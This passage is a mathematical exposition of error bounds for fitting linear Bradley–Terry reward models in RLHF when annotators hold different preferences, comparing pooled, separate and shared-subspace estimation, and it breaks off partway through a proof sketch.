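# Error bounds for learning linear Bradley–Terry rewards from many heterogeneous annotators

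## Linear Bradley–Terry rewards and the error bound for one annotator

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, chiefly large language models, on people's judgements of the systems' outputs. Usually, a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers fit a numerical score, called the reward, to many such choices and then train the model to produce responses that score highly. The standard procedure fits one reward to everyone's choices. But people want different things from a response, so a body of statistical theory that began around 2024 gives each annotator a separate reward. An annotator here is a person or group that provides comparisons based on one persistent reward. The main results are error bounds, which are inequalities that hold with high probability and relate the error in the estimated rewards to the number of annotators,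 the number of comparisons from each, and the complexity of the rewards.

Much of this work builds on the single-annotator bound that Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. Most of the quantities that matter with many annotators already appear there.

### From choices to a fitted reward

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual pipeline in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers. Annotators then compare pairs of the model's responses, and developers fit a reward to their choices. Finally, developers train the policy, the model viewed as a rule for responding to prompts, to earn a high reward without drifting far from where it started. Comparisons are popular because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write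 an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have a single correct answer to imitate.

The Bradley–Terry model links choices to rewards. Write s for the prompt, a₁ and a₀ for the two responses, and R for the annotator's reward. Then

P(annotator prefers a₁ to a₀) = σ(R(s,a₁) − R(s,a₀)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, the annotator chooses each with probability 50%. The probability of choosing the better response rises to 73% when the reward gap is 1 and 98% when it is 4. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding the same constant to every reward has no observable effect.

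A linear reward has the form R(s,a) = ⟨θ, φ(s,a)⟩, the inner product of an unknown parameter vector θ with a known feature vector φ(s,a) of length d. In practice, φ is the output of a pretrained language model with its last layer removed, a list of numbers summarising the prompt and response. Liu and colleagues list d = 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and Mistral 7B, and 12,288 for GPT-3. The theory holds φ fixed, whereas real reward training often adjusts the whole network. This simplification matters because Zhu and colleagues' bound for rewards that depend nonlinearly on their parameters has an extra term that stays the same however many comparisons are collected.

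With a linear reward, a comparison depends on the two responses only through the feature difference x = φ(s,a₁) − φ(s,a₀), and the choice probability becomes σ(⟨θ,x⟩). Fitting the reward is therefore ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. Given n comparisons, with yᵢ = 1 if the annotator chose a₁ and yᵢ = 0 otherwise, the log-likelihood of θ is

∑ᵢ [ yᵢ log σ(⟨θ,xᵢ⟩) + (1 − yᵢ) log σ(−⟨θ,xᵢ⟩) ].

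The maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ is the vector that maximizes this sum. Zhu and colleagues search only among vectors of length at most B whose coordinates sum to zero, and they assume that no feature vector is longer than L. Reward differences then lie between −2LB and 2LB.

Without the cap on length, the estimate may not exist. If some θ ranks every pair as the annotator did, scaling θ up always raises the likelihood, so no finite vector attains the maximum. Candès and Sur (2018) recall this classical result in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*. In that case, the capped estimate lies on the boundary of the permitted ball, so the analyst's choice of B determines its length, which carries no information about the annotator.

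### The bound and where it comes from

Let θ⋆ be the true parameter vector and let Σ be the average of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ, the covariance matrix of the feature differences. The covariance norm of a vector v is ‖v‖_Σ = √(vᵀΣv). Zhu and colleagues prove that for any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ).

C is an unspecified universal constant, and γ measures the curvature of the logistic loss. The small term λI, where I is the identity matrix, accounts for directions that the data don't cover. λ can be zero when Σ is invertible. Otherwise, choosing λ of order d/(γ²B²n) increases the bound by only a constant factor. Up to constants and the confidence term, the error is therefore √(d/n)/γ.

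The proof takes the loss to be the negative log-likelihood divided by n. Its gradient at the true θ⋆ is an average of terms (pᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, where pᵢ is the true probability that yᵢ = 1. Each factor pᵢ − yᵢ has mean zero and size at most one, so this gradient is purely noise from the annotator's random choices. Once the gradient is rescaled by the inverse of the covariance, each of the d directions contributes at most about 1/n to its squared length. A concentration inequality then gives a total of order (d + log(1/δ))/n with high probability, which is where the d/n in the error bound comes from.

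Curvature pulls the other way. The second derivative of the loss is the average of σ′(⟨θ,xᵢ⟩)xᵢxᵢᵀ, where σ′ = σ(1 − σ) is the slope of the logistic curve. On the permitted range that slope never falls below

γ = 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)),

so moving away from θ⋆ by Δ adds at least a constant times γ‖Δ‖²_Σ to the loss, on top of the linear effect of the gradient. (The printed lemma has LB in these exponents; the proof has 2LB, which is what the length of a feature difference calls for.) Since θ̂ has a loss no higher than that of θ⋆, the linear gain from noise must cover the curvature penalty. This gives γ‖Δ‖²_Σ ≲ √(d/n)·‖Δ‖_Σ, and dividing by γ‖Δ‖_Σ yields the bound.

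The argument adapts work by Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, who gave each of d items its own score instead of describing items by features. They proved upper and lower bounds on the error that match up to constants, and showed that the error depends on which pairs of items people compare.

### The price of near-certain choices

The bound contains 1/γ, and γ shrinks roughly like e^(−2LB). The table shows how this affects the number of comparisons the bound requires for a fixed error, relative to the number required when the reward range is near zero.

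| Largest reward gap (2LB) | Chance of choosing the better response at that gap | γ | Relative number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 200 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | about 560,000 |

The logistic curve is almost flat at both ends, so a comparison with a near-certain outcome gives very little information about the size of the reward gap. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a practical consequence. Two good responses may differ a great deal in reward and yet both beat a poor third response nearly every time, so comparing each with the third reveals almost nothing about which of the two is better.

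How much the factor 1/γ affects the error on real data depends on the feature differences. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, study prediction loss instead of parameter error. They show that for Gaussian features a polynomial dependence on signal strength suffices, so an exponential one is far too pessimistic. Some exponential dependence is unavoidable if one assumes only that the features have light (sub-Gaussian) tails. Chen and colleagues also obtain a polynomial dependence, by letting the algorithm choose which responses to compare as it learns. The factor 1/γ is best read as a worst case for a fixed dataset when one assumes little about its geometry.

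### Why the error is in the covariance norm

Expanding the definition shows that ‖Δ‖²_Σ is the average of ⟨Δ,xᵢ⟩² over the dataset, so the covariance norm is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward gap over the pairs the annotator saw. Error in a direction in which no pair differed contributes nothing, which is reasonable because no choice could have revealed anything about that direction. The later paper *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), which treats a learner with uncertain beliefs about the state of its environment, also describes a weighted norm of this kind as the natural scale for the parameter error.

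Readers often want a bound on the ordinary distance ‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖₂ instead, which they can get by dividing the original bound by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026), which applies the bound of Zhu and colleagues to two reward functions at once, presents this conversion as a simpler but weaker option.

Every feature difference has length at most 2L, so the d eigenvalues of Σ sum to at most 4L², and the smallest is at most 4L²/d. Converting a bound from the covariance norm to ordinary distance therefore multiplies it by at least √d/(2L). With L fixed, an error of order √(d/n) in the covariance norm becomes one of order d/√n at best in ordinary distance, and the number of comparisons needed grows like d² instead of d. Rescaling the features does not help, because doubling their length halves the parameter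 vector and leaves the relative error unchanged. Any theorem that assumes the smallest eigenvalue stays above a fixed constant as d grows therefore also assumes that the feature vectors grow longer.

### From parameter error to a worse policy

Even if a reward estimate is accurate on the annotated pairs, a policy that maximises it can choose bad responses. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with one prompt and four responses, whose true rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. The dataset compares the first response with the second n − 1 times and the second with the third only once. In that single comparison, the annotator picks the second response, which is worse, with probability about 0.27. When this happens, the fitted reward rates the first two responses too highly, and a policy that maximises it picks one of them, whose true reward is at least 1 below that of the best response. The expected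 loss stays above 0.1 however large n is, because increasing n only adds comparisons of the first two responses.

Pessimism is their remedy. One collects all parameter vectors that lie within the error bound of θ̂, scores each policy by its worst value over that set, and picks the policy with the best worst-case score. This amounts to subtracting from a policy's estimated value a penalty equal to the error bound multiplied by

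‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (E[φ(s,π(s))] − v)‖₂,

where E[φ(s,π(s))] is the average feature vector of the responses that policy π gives. For the policy one wants to match, this quantity is the coverage coefficient. It is small when the policy's average features point in directions that many comparisons explored, and large when they point elsewhere. The analyst may choose the reference vector v freely, because subtracting the same vector from all features leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The choice can matter a great deal. If two responses have features (1,1) and (1,0), comparisons between them can never reveal the first coordinate. With v = 0 the coefficient grows without limit as λ shrinks, while v = (1,0) keeps it at 1 or below.

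The pessimistic policy's suboptimality, meaning the value it loses relative to the best policy, is at most a constant times the error bound multiplied by the best policy's coverage coefficient. Suppose that θ⋆ lies in the set, as it does with high probability. Then the chosen policy's true value is at least its worst-case score, which is at least as high as any other policy's. The loss therefore comes only from the penalty on the best policy, and the coverage coefficient controls the size of that penalty. Under plain maximisation, the loss also depends on how well the data cover the policy it picks. In the example above, the best response never appeared in a comparison, but its features exactly match the difference between the first two responses. Its coverage coefficient is therefore close to 1, and the pessimistic policy's loss falls like 1/√n.

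Zhu and colleagues show that this rate is the best possible in general. Once n exceeds a multiple of dΛ², no method can guarantee a suboptimality below a constant times Λ√(d/n) on every problem with a coverage coefficient of at most Λ. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) also derives a lower bound, in terms of coverage and dimension, for every method that learns from a fixed set of comparisons.

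Pessimism may not need to be built in explicitly. Zhu and colleagues regard the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model as a rough substitute, because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that, under an objective with such a penalty, acting on the current estimate achieves the same order of error as more elaborate constructions, although the error bound includes a factor that grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. This is consistent with the four-response example, in which the policy maximises the fitted reward without a penalty.

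### Fifty comparisons and 4,096 dimensions

Suppose one person supplies n = 50 comparisons and the features have d = 4,096 coordinates. Then √(d/n) is about 9. With reward gaps of up to 4, dividing by γ gives an error bound of about 512, even with the unknown constant C set to 1. Two reward gaps between −4 and 4 can differ by at most 8, so the bound rules out nothing. Even if reward gaps reached only 2, lowering the bound to 1 would take about 370,000 comparisons from that person.

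Even a sharper proof could not give a useful error bound for the separate fit, because 50 feature differences span at most 50 directions and the person's choices carry no information about the remaining 4,046 or more. If the 50 differences are linearly independent, then for any pattern of choices, even coin flips, some parameter vector fits perfectly. Candès and Sur report a threshold for coin-flip labels, due to Thomas Cover: in high dimensions, a perfect fit almost always exists when d/n is above 1/2 and almost never exists when it is below. Here d/n is about 82, and it would take about 8,200 comparisons to bring it down to 1/2.

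Improving on the lower bound requires stronger assumptions about the rewards. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, assume that all M annotators' parameter vectors lie in a common subspace of dimension r, much smaller than d. Everyone's comparisons then help to estimate the subspace, and each annotator's own comparisons are needed only to estimate r coefficients within it.

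Under that assumption, there are three things to estimate. The first is each annotator's reward, which a personalised system needs. The second is the shared subspace, which is mainly useful for people who have not yet supplied any data. The third is one collective policy for everybody, which also requires a welfare criterion, a rule for weighing one annotator's gain against another's loss. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others. Thousands of annotators may determine the subspace accurately while the reward of someone with five comparisons remains almost undetermined. A collective policy can also be close to the best available even though many individual rewards are badly wrong in directions that do not affect the choice between policies.

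## What a single reward fitted to everyone's comparisons estimates

The simplest remedy for having too few comparisons per person is to ignore who made each comparison and fit one reward to all N comparisons. With 1,000 annotators who supply 50 comparisons each, this pooled fit lowers the ratio of dimensions to comparisons from 82 to 0.08. But when annotators have different rewards, the pooled fit generally converges to something other than their average reward, and more data does not remove this error.

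### An average of logistic curves

Let θₘ be annotator m's parameter vector and θ̄ the average over all M annotators. If a randomly chosen annotator compares two responses with feature difference x, the probability of choosing the first is

p̄(x) = (1/M) ∑ₘ σ(⟨θₘ,x⟩).

A single Bradley–Terry model with the average reward gives a preference probability of σ(⟨θ̄,x⟩). This generally differs from the average of the annotators' individual probabilities because the logistic function is curved. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models is not, in general, a Bradley–Terry model.

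Suppose that the reward gap between two responses, first minus second, is +2 for 60% of annotators and −4 for the other 40%. The average gap is −0.4. The first group chooses the first response 88% of the time and the second group chooses it 2% of the time, so the pooled probability of choosing it is 54%. The fitted gap is therefore about +0.14, which ranks the first response higher even though its average reward is lower. The minority's preference is twice as strong as the majority's, but this has little effect on its choices, because with a gap of −2 it would still choose the first response only 12% of the time.

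Shirali and colleagues approximate the pooled probability by σ(Δ̄) + ½σ″(Δ̄)V, where Δ̄ is the average gap and V is the variance of the gap across annotators. The second derivative σ″(Δ̄) has the opposite sign to Δ̄, so disagreement moves the probability towards 50%. If the gaps are spread symmetrically around the average, the pooled probability never crosses 50%, and the majority still favours the response with the higher average reward. The majority can favour the other response only if the spread is asymmetric, as when a large group has a mild preference and a small group has a strong opposite one.

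As the number of response pairs grows, the pooled fit converges to the vector θ_pool for which the average of (σ(⟨θ_pool,x⟩) − p̄(x))x is zero. If a randomly drawn annotator makes each comparison, the single-annotator proof carries over with θ_pool in place of θ⋆, so the sampling error around θ_pool shrinks like √(d/N). The distance from θ_pool to θ̄ does not depend on N. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) simulated this with four features and four distributions of annotator parameters. In every case the error of the pooled fit levelled off above zero as the sample grew.

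The problem comes from fitting the reward to comparisons. If annotators gave numerical scores instead, ordinary least squares would converge to the average reward, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) show in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

### The pooled fit as a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the pooled fit ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a random annotator prefers the response to another drawn at random. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points according to their position on each ballot. The result assumes that the reward function can give every response any score, that the data contain all pairs equally often, and that a small penalty keeps the scores finite.

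*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) derives an equation that explains the ranking. At the optimum, a response's win rate in the data equals its win rate under the fitted reward plus a small term proportional to that reward. Every response is compared with the same set of responses, so a higher fitted reward must go with a higher observed win rate. A linear reward with d features meets a weaker condition, which is that the model must reproduce the average features of the chosen responses. Its ranking can therefore differ from the Borda count when the features do not distinguish every response.

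If annotators choose without noise, a response's Borda count is the average of its percentile ranks in their orderings. An annotator who values one response enormously can only rank it first. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. If 80% of the students come from high-income families, most will prefer responses without information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The pooled fit then gives this information a low score, even though its benefit to the other 20% far outweighs the inconvenience to the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that limiting the influence of extreme preferences can also be desirable, since catering to the people who hold them could be dangerous.

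Their experiment with language-model rewards used comparisons labelled half for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They tested the rewards on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward trained on both halves preferred the harmful answer in 25% of cases, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels and 52% for one trained only on the helpfulness labels. This shows that pooling two criteria produces a compromise between them, although averaging the two separate rewards might also have given an intermediate figure.

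The Borda count also depends on which responses the developers compared. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of annotator and three responses. One type's rewards are 6, 1 and 4, and the other's are 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average. The first two responses appear equally often in the data. Raising the third response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% switches the pooled fit's top response from the second to the first, even with unlimited data.

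To see how often this could happen with real opinions, they estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 Pew survey questions. Changing how answer options were sampled could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. These figures depend on the choice model used to turn survey answers into rewards, but they suggest that the problem also occurs outside contrived examples.

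Richer features do not always reduce the pooled fit's excess loss. Suppose three annotators with strong preferences rank three responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No single reward can reproduce this cycle, because reward gaps around a cycle must sum to zero. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits the excess loss into a part due to features that fail to separate responses and a part due to preferences that no single reward can fit. Richer features shrink the first part but can enlarge the second by exposing more cycles. In the paper's experiments on synthetic data and three preference datasets, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

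### How pooling can hide a compromise

In an example by Zhong and colleagues, half the population assigns rewards of 1, ½ and 0 to alternatives A, B and C, while the other half assigns 0, ½ and 1. For every pair, the two halves' choice probabilities average to 50%. The pooled data are therefore the same as if everyone were indifferent, and the fitted rewards are equal apart from sampling noise. A policy that maximises them may choose A or C and leave half the population with a reward of 0.

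Here the pooled fit gets the average right, since all three alternatives have an average reward of ½, but it loses the distribution of rewards around that average. Retaining the labels shows that B gives both halves a reward of ½, and a welfare criterion based on the product or the minimum of the two rewards selects B. An accurate estimate of the average reward would not be enough for either criterion.

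Pooling can also rank a compromise first even though it has the lowest average reward. Shirali and colleagues consider three equally common types of reader. One gives short, medium and long summaries the rewards 0, 1 and 4, another gives them 4, 1 and 0, and the third gives them 0, 1 and 0. The medium summary has an average reward of 1, while the other two each average 1.33, yet it beats each of them 50.3% of the time and comes first in the pooled fit.

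### When the average reward can be recovered

In general, no algorithm can recover the average reward from these anonymous choices, because populations with different averages can produce identical data. In the 60/40 example, a population in which everyone has a gap of +0.14 would produce the same choices. The error can also be much larger. If two annotators together choose the first response 60% of the time, both may have a gap of 0.41, or one may have a gap of 20 and the other −1.39, for an average of 9.3. Procaccia and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, some pair of annotators makes the error arbitrarily large, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues show that, under every continuous model of choice, it is also impossible in general to recover the ranking by average reward.

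These results allow arbitrary rewards. Restricting rewards to linear ones partly helps, because the logistic function is almost straight near zero and p̄(x) ≈ ½ + ¼⟨θ̄,x⟩ when x is small. Comparisons between nearly identical responses would therefore identify the average θ̄ if they covered every direction. But this would take many comparisons, since an average gap of 0.1 moves the choice probability by only 2.5 percentage points, and the sampling error falls to that size only after about 400 comparisons. Procaccia and colleagues also note that, under further assumptions, the separate groups can be identified without labels if there are enough alternatives.

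Otherwise the data must contain more than anonymous choices. Shirali and colleagues show that two choices known to come from the same person are enough to estimate how much annotators disagree, and they use this estimate to correct the pooled objective. If a person judges the same pair twice, the probability of choosing the same response both times depends on how much choice probabilities vary between people. Converting that variation into a variance of reward gaps relies on an approximation that works poorly when disagreement is large. In the 60/40 example, the approximation gives a variance of 3.1 instead of the correct 8.6, even using the true average gap.

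An exact method collects a label from every type of annotator on every pair and keeps only the pairs on which they all agree. The odds that everyone chooses the first response rather than the second are e raised to the sum of their reward gaps, so the average gap can be estimated from unanimous choices. But this discards most of the data, since five annotators in the 60/40 proportions would all agree only about 0.2% of the time. For methods that train the policy directly from choices, Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, every loss function that recovers the right policy must discard the disagreements. They suggest fitting a separate reward for each type and then averaging, which avoids discarding data if the separate rewards can be learned.

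Echenique and colleagues use response times instead. In their model, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold in favour of one option, so stronger preferences lead to faster choices. Each choice can be weighted by its response time so that the weighted choice's expected value equals that person's reward gap. Regressing these weighted choices on the feature differences recovers θ̄, even if every annotator is anonymous and makes only one choice. The theorem guarantees convergence but gives no rate, and it assumes everyone has the same threshold. On choices by 98 people between sooner and later payments, the estimate's cosine similarity to the target was about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for the pooled fit. Bias was therefore small in this dataset, which had only two features.

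*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proposes another kind of label, which records whether a response exceeds a fixed quality threshold. If rewards are normally distributed across annotators, two such thresholds identify the mean and spread of each response's reward.

### Differences in reliability

Differences in how carefully annotators apply a shared reward damage a ranking far less than disagreement about values. Suppose annotator m chooses the first response with probability σ(κₘ⟨θ,x⟩), where the scale κₘ is large for a consistent annotator and zero for someone who answers at random. As long as no scale is negative and at least one is positive, the majority in every pair still favours the better response. If 60% of annotators have κ = 1 and the rest answer at random, a true gap of 2 shrinks to a pooled gap of about 1. The Borda ranking also stays correct when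 the same mix of annotators judges every pair.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, estimate the reward and the scales together. They model the scale as κ(c) = ψ₀(c) + ⟨γ,ψ(c)⟩, where c describes the annotator, ψ₀ and ψ are known functions, and γ is unknown. Doubling θ and halving every scale would leave all choice probabilities unchanged. The term ψ₀ prevents this because its coefficient is fixed at 1, provided that ψ₀ is not itself a linear combination of the entries of ψ. The algorithm alternates between a gradient step for θ and one for γ. After T rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ − 1/N,

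‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖² + ‖γ̂ − γ⋆‖² ≤ ρᵀb² + c₁ log(1/δ) / ((1 − ρ)N).

In the first term, ρ is a number below 1, T is the number of rounds, and b bounds the distance between the starting point and the truth. This term shrinks to zero as the algorithm runs. The second term is the statistical error, which shrinks like 1/N because all annotators contribute to the same θ. The theorem requires a starting point near the truth, sufficiently varied data and only weak interaction between the errors in θ and γ. It also treats d as fixed and absorbs it into the constant c₁, so it can't be used to estimate how many comparisons 4,096 features would need. Under further conditions the estimates are asymptotically normal, which provides confidence intervals for rewards. In simulations with five parameters, the nominal 95% intervals contained the truth about 95% of the time.

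Reliability and values are harder to separate when scales can be negative. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) allows scales from −1 to 1 and calls a worker at −1 adversarial. Each annotator's rewards are a multiple of the same reward vector, so the matrix of all annotators' rewards has rank one. In the example by Zhong and colleagues, the two halves of the population have opposite rewards apart from a constant, so this model fits them perfectly with scales of 1 and −1. It would label half the population adversarial, and reversing the signs of the reward and all the scales would move that label to the other half. Comparisons alone are not enough to tell whether these people are sabotaging the task or want something else.

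### Bias against variance

Pooling has lower variance than separate fits but adds bias. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (Duan and Wang, 2022) analyses this trade-off for M normal distributions with variance 1, n observations from each, and means within δ of a common centre. Estimating each mean separately gives a mean squared error of 1/n. Pooling gives an error of order 1/(Mn) + δ², which is lower when δ is well below 1/√n. For logistic rewards in d dimensions, the squared errors in the covariance norm, omitting the curvature factor γ, are of order d/n for separate fits and d/N plus a squared bias for the pooled fit.

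The size of the bias depends on which gap the pooled fit is meant to estimate. In the 60/40 example, the pooled gap of 0.14 differs from the average gap by 0.54, from the majority's gap by 1.86, and from the minority's by 4.14. A pooled fit may therefore be tolerable for a collective policy but useless for personalisation.

Duan and Wang also propose a compromise that fits a separate estimate for each annotator but penalises its distance from a common centre. With a penalty weight of order √(d/n), the method adapts to the amount of disagreement, which need not be known in advance. For normal means, its error matches the smaller of the separate and pooled errors up to logarithmic factors.

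There is little room to do better under this assumption alone. *Minimax Estimation for Personalized Federated Learning* (2021) studies learning from many clients with separate datasets. It proves that either full pooling or fully separate training always achieves the best possible worst-case rate, depending on how far apart the clients' parameters are. Pooling gives a biased reward, and separate training with 50 comparisons per person and thousands of features leaves each reward almost undetermined. Assuming a shared subspace, by contrast, does not require annotators to be close together. In the three-alternative example, the two opposed halves are far apart, but their parameter vectors lie on a single line.

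## Estimating all annotators' rewards jointly in a shared subspace

Two papers from spring 2024 derive error bounds for annotators whose rewards lie in a shared subspace. The bounds show a gain from sharing only when there are hundreds of annotators, and the proofs require each annotator to supply more comparisons than there are features.

### The model and the joint fit

In the model of Zhong and colleagues, annotator m's parameter vector is

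θₘ = Uαₘ.

Here U is a d × r matrix, the same for all annotators, whose orthonormal columns span the shared subspace. The vector αₘ is annotator m's head, a list of r coefficients. If rewards depended only on how detailed and how formal a response is, r would be 2 and each head would contain two numbers.

Since ⟨Uαₘ,x⟩ = ⟨αₘ,Uᵀx⟩, a choice depends on the feature difference x only through the r numbers in Uᵀx. The difficult part is estimating U, because once U is known, each annotator can be fitted by logistic regression on r features instead of d. With 50 comparisons and r = 8, √(r/n) is 0.4, whereas √(d/n) was about 9 for the separate fit with 4,096 features.

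Judging by the number of parameters, joint estimation should be easy. The matrix U has dr entries and the heads have Mr, whereas separate fits have Md parameters in total. With d = 4,096, r = 8 and M = 1,000, the joint model has 40,768 parameters, or about 41 per annotator, while separate fits have about 4.1 million, or 4,096 per annotator. For the same d and r, the joint model has fewer parameters whenever there are at least nine annotators.

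The data determine the subspace spanned by the columns of U but not U itself, because rotating the columns and applying the matching rotation to every head leaves all rewards unchanged. Individual coefficients of a fitted head therefore need not correspond to recognizable qualities such as detail or formality.

Zhong and colleagues estimate U and all the heads together by maximum likelihood. They maximise

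∑ₘ ∑ᵢ [ yₘᵢ log σ(⟨Uαₘ,xₘᵢ⟩) + (1 − yₘᵢ) log σ(−⟨Uαₘ,xₘᵢ⟩) ]

over all matrices U with orthonormal columns and all heads of length at most B. This is the single-annotator log-likelihood summed over annotators. The estimate of annotator m's reward is then θ̂ₘ = Ûα̂ₘ. The analyst has to choose r beforehand.

Unlike ordinary logistic regression, this problem is not convex, because U and the heads are multiplied together. An iterative search could stop at a local maximum, and the theorem covers only a global maximum. Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, note that finding the global optimum in such problems is NP-hard in general. They study the same model with numerical responses instead of choices, and prove that with enough data every local optimum of a slightly modified squared loss gives a subspace close to the true one. Zhong and colleagues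 have no such result for comparisons.

### The error bound

Zhong and colleagues first posted their paper in March 2024 and have since revised and retitled it. In the current version, Theorem 3.3 states that if n is much larger than d + log(M/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ every annotator's estimate satisfies

‖θ̂ₘ − θₘ⋆‖²_Σₘ ≤ (C/n) · ( r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ) ),

where Σₘ is the covariance matrix of annotator m's own feature differences and C does not depend on n or M.

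The middle term is the error from learning the subspace. Divided by n, it becomes d r² log d / N, so every comparison from every annotator reduces it. The first term, r²/n, is the error from estimating an annotator's own head, and adding other annotators does not reduce it. This term is a factor of r larger than one would expect for a head with only r coefficients, and the extra factor comes from the proof.

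The last term is there because the guarantee holds for all M annotators at once. Each person's choices contain independent noise, so the largest estimation error among 100,000 people will be larger than the largest among 100. In the first version of the paper, this term was r log(M/δ)/(Mn), which shrinks as annotators join. That cannot be right in general, because each annotator has a separate head to estimate, and the noise in one person's choices does not average out against the noise in another's. The revision corrects the term.

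For separate fits, the corresponding quantity in brackets is d + log(M/δ). The table compares the two for d = 4,096, r = 8 and δ = 0.05, with all constants set to 1.

| Annotators (M) | Parameters per annotator in the joint model | Joint bound, times n | Separate bound, times n | Separate divided by joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 336 | 21,876 | 4,104 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 41 | 2,254 | 4,106 | 1.8 |
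| 10,000 | 11 | 294 | 4,108 | 14 |
| 100,000 | 8.3 | 100 | 4,111 | 41 |

The joint bound is smaller only when M exceeds about r² log d, or roughly 530 here. With 1,000 annotators, the bound on the squared error is lower by a factor of 1.8 and the bound on the error itself by a factor of 1.35. With 100,000 annotators, the factors are 41 and 6.4. Apart from the logarithmic term, the reduction in the squared-error bound cannot exceed a factor of d/r², which is 64.

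These figures depend strongly on r. Doubling r to 16 raises the break-even point to about 2,130 annotators and lowers the largest possible gain to 16. At r = 64 the joint bound is never better than the separate one, even though the joint model still has far fewer parameters.

The break-even point is probably pessimistic. Counting parameters gives a break-even point of nine annotators, and most of the difference comes from the proof. In a simulation by Zhong and colleagues with d = 24, r = 3 and 24 annotators, policies based on the joint fit did better than policies based on separate fits, even though the number of annotators was below r² log d, which is about 29.

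### Diversity and the design of the comparisons

The theorem requires the annotators' heads to cover every direction of the subspace. If every head αₘ has length about 1, the r eigenvalues of the r × r matrix (1/M) ∑ₘ αₘαₘᵀ sum to about 1, so the smallest is at most about 1/r. The diversity condition requires the smallest eigenvalue to be at least a fixed fraction of 1/r, so no direction of the subspace is much rarer among the annotators than the others.

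Tripuraneni and colleagues explain why some condition of this kind is unavoidable. If all heads lie in r − 1 of the r directions, the responses in the dataset contain no information about the last direction, so no method can recover it. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, use the same condition for regression. They note that it holds with high probability if the heads are drawn independently from a normal distribution with similar variance in every direction.

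Annotators can satisfy this diversity condition without disagreeing. If r = 1, it holds whether everyone has the same reward or two halves of the population have opposite rewards. A concern that few annotators share violates it. Suppose that r = 2, that 990 of 1,000 annotators have heads along the first direction, and that the other 10 have heads along the second. The smallest eigenvalue is then 0.01 instead of the ideal 0.5, and the proof's bound on the squared error of the subspace is about 5,000 times as large as with an even split. Some of that increase comes from slack in the proof. But only the choices of those 10 people, who most need the second direction, reveal it, so any method will estimate it less accurately than the first.

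The other assumption is that all annotators judge pairs drawn from the same distribution, and that the covariance matrix Σ⋆ of the feature differences under that distribution has all its eigenvalues between two positive constants. A chat service whose users rate answers to their own prompts would not meet the first condition, since a programmer and a novelist would see pairs from different distributions.

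The second part becomes harder to satisfy as d grows, because keeping every eigenvalue above a constant requires longer feature vectors. If each eigenvalue is at least 1 and d = 4,096, some feature differences must have a length of 64 or more, so the theorem must cover reward gaps of 64 even for parameter vectors of length 1. The curvature factor γ, which the constant C absorbs, is then about 10⁻²⁸.

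Capping feature differences at a length of 4 avoids this, but the eigenvalues then average at most 0.004. If they are equal, an annotator whose parameter vector has length 1 has a typical reward gap of at most 0.06 and picks the better response less than 52% of the time. The theorem is therefore most informative about how the error depends on n and M when d is fixed. The result of Chardon and colleagues for Gaussian features gives some reason to think that the exponential factor comes from the proof technique, but nobody has extended that argument to the joint fit.

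### From the total error to each annotator's error

The proof first bounds the total squared error over all annotators, then the error in the subspace, and finally each annotator's error. These steps show where the extra factor of r comes from and what the diversity condition is for.

Applied to M unrelated parameter vectors, the single-annotator argument gives a total squared error of order Md/n, which is no better than separate fits.

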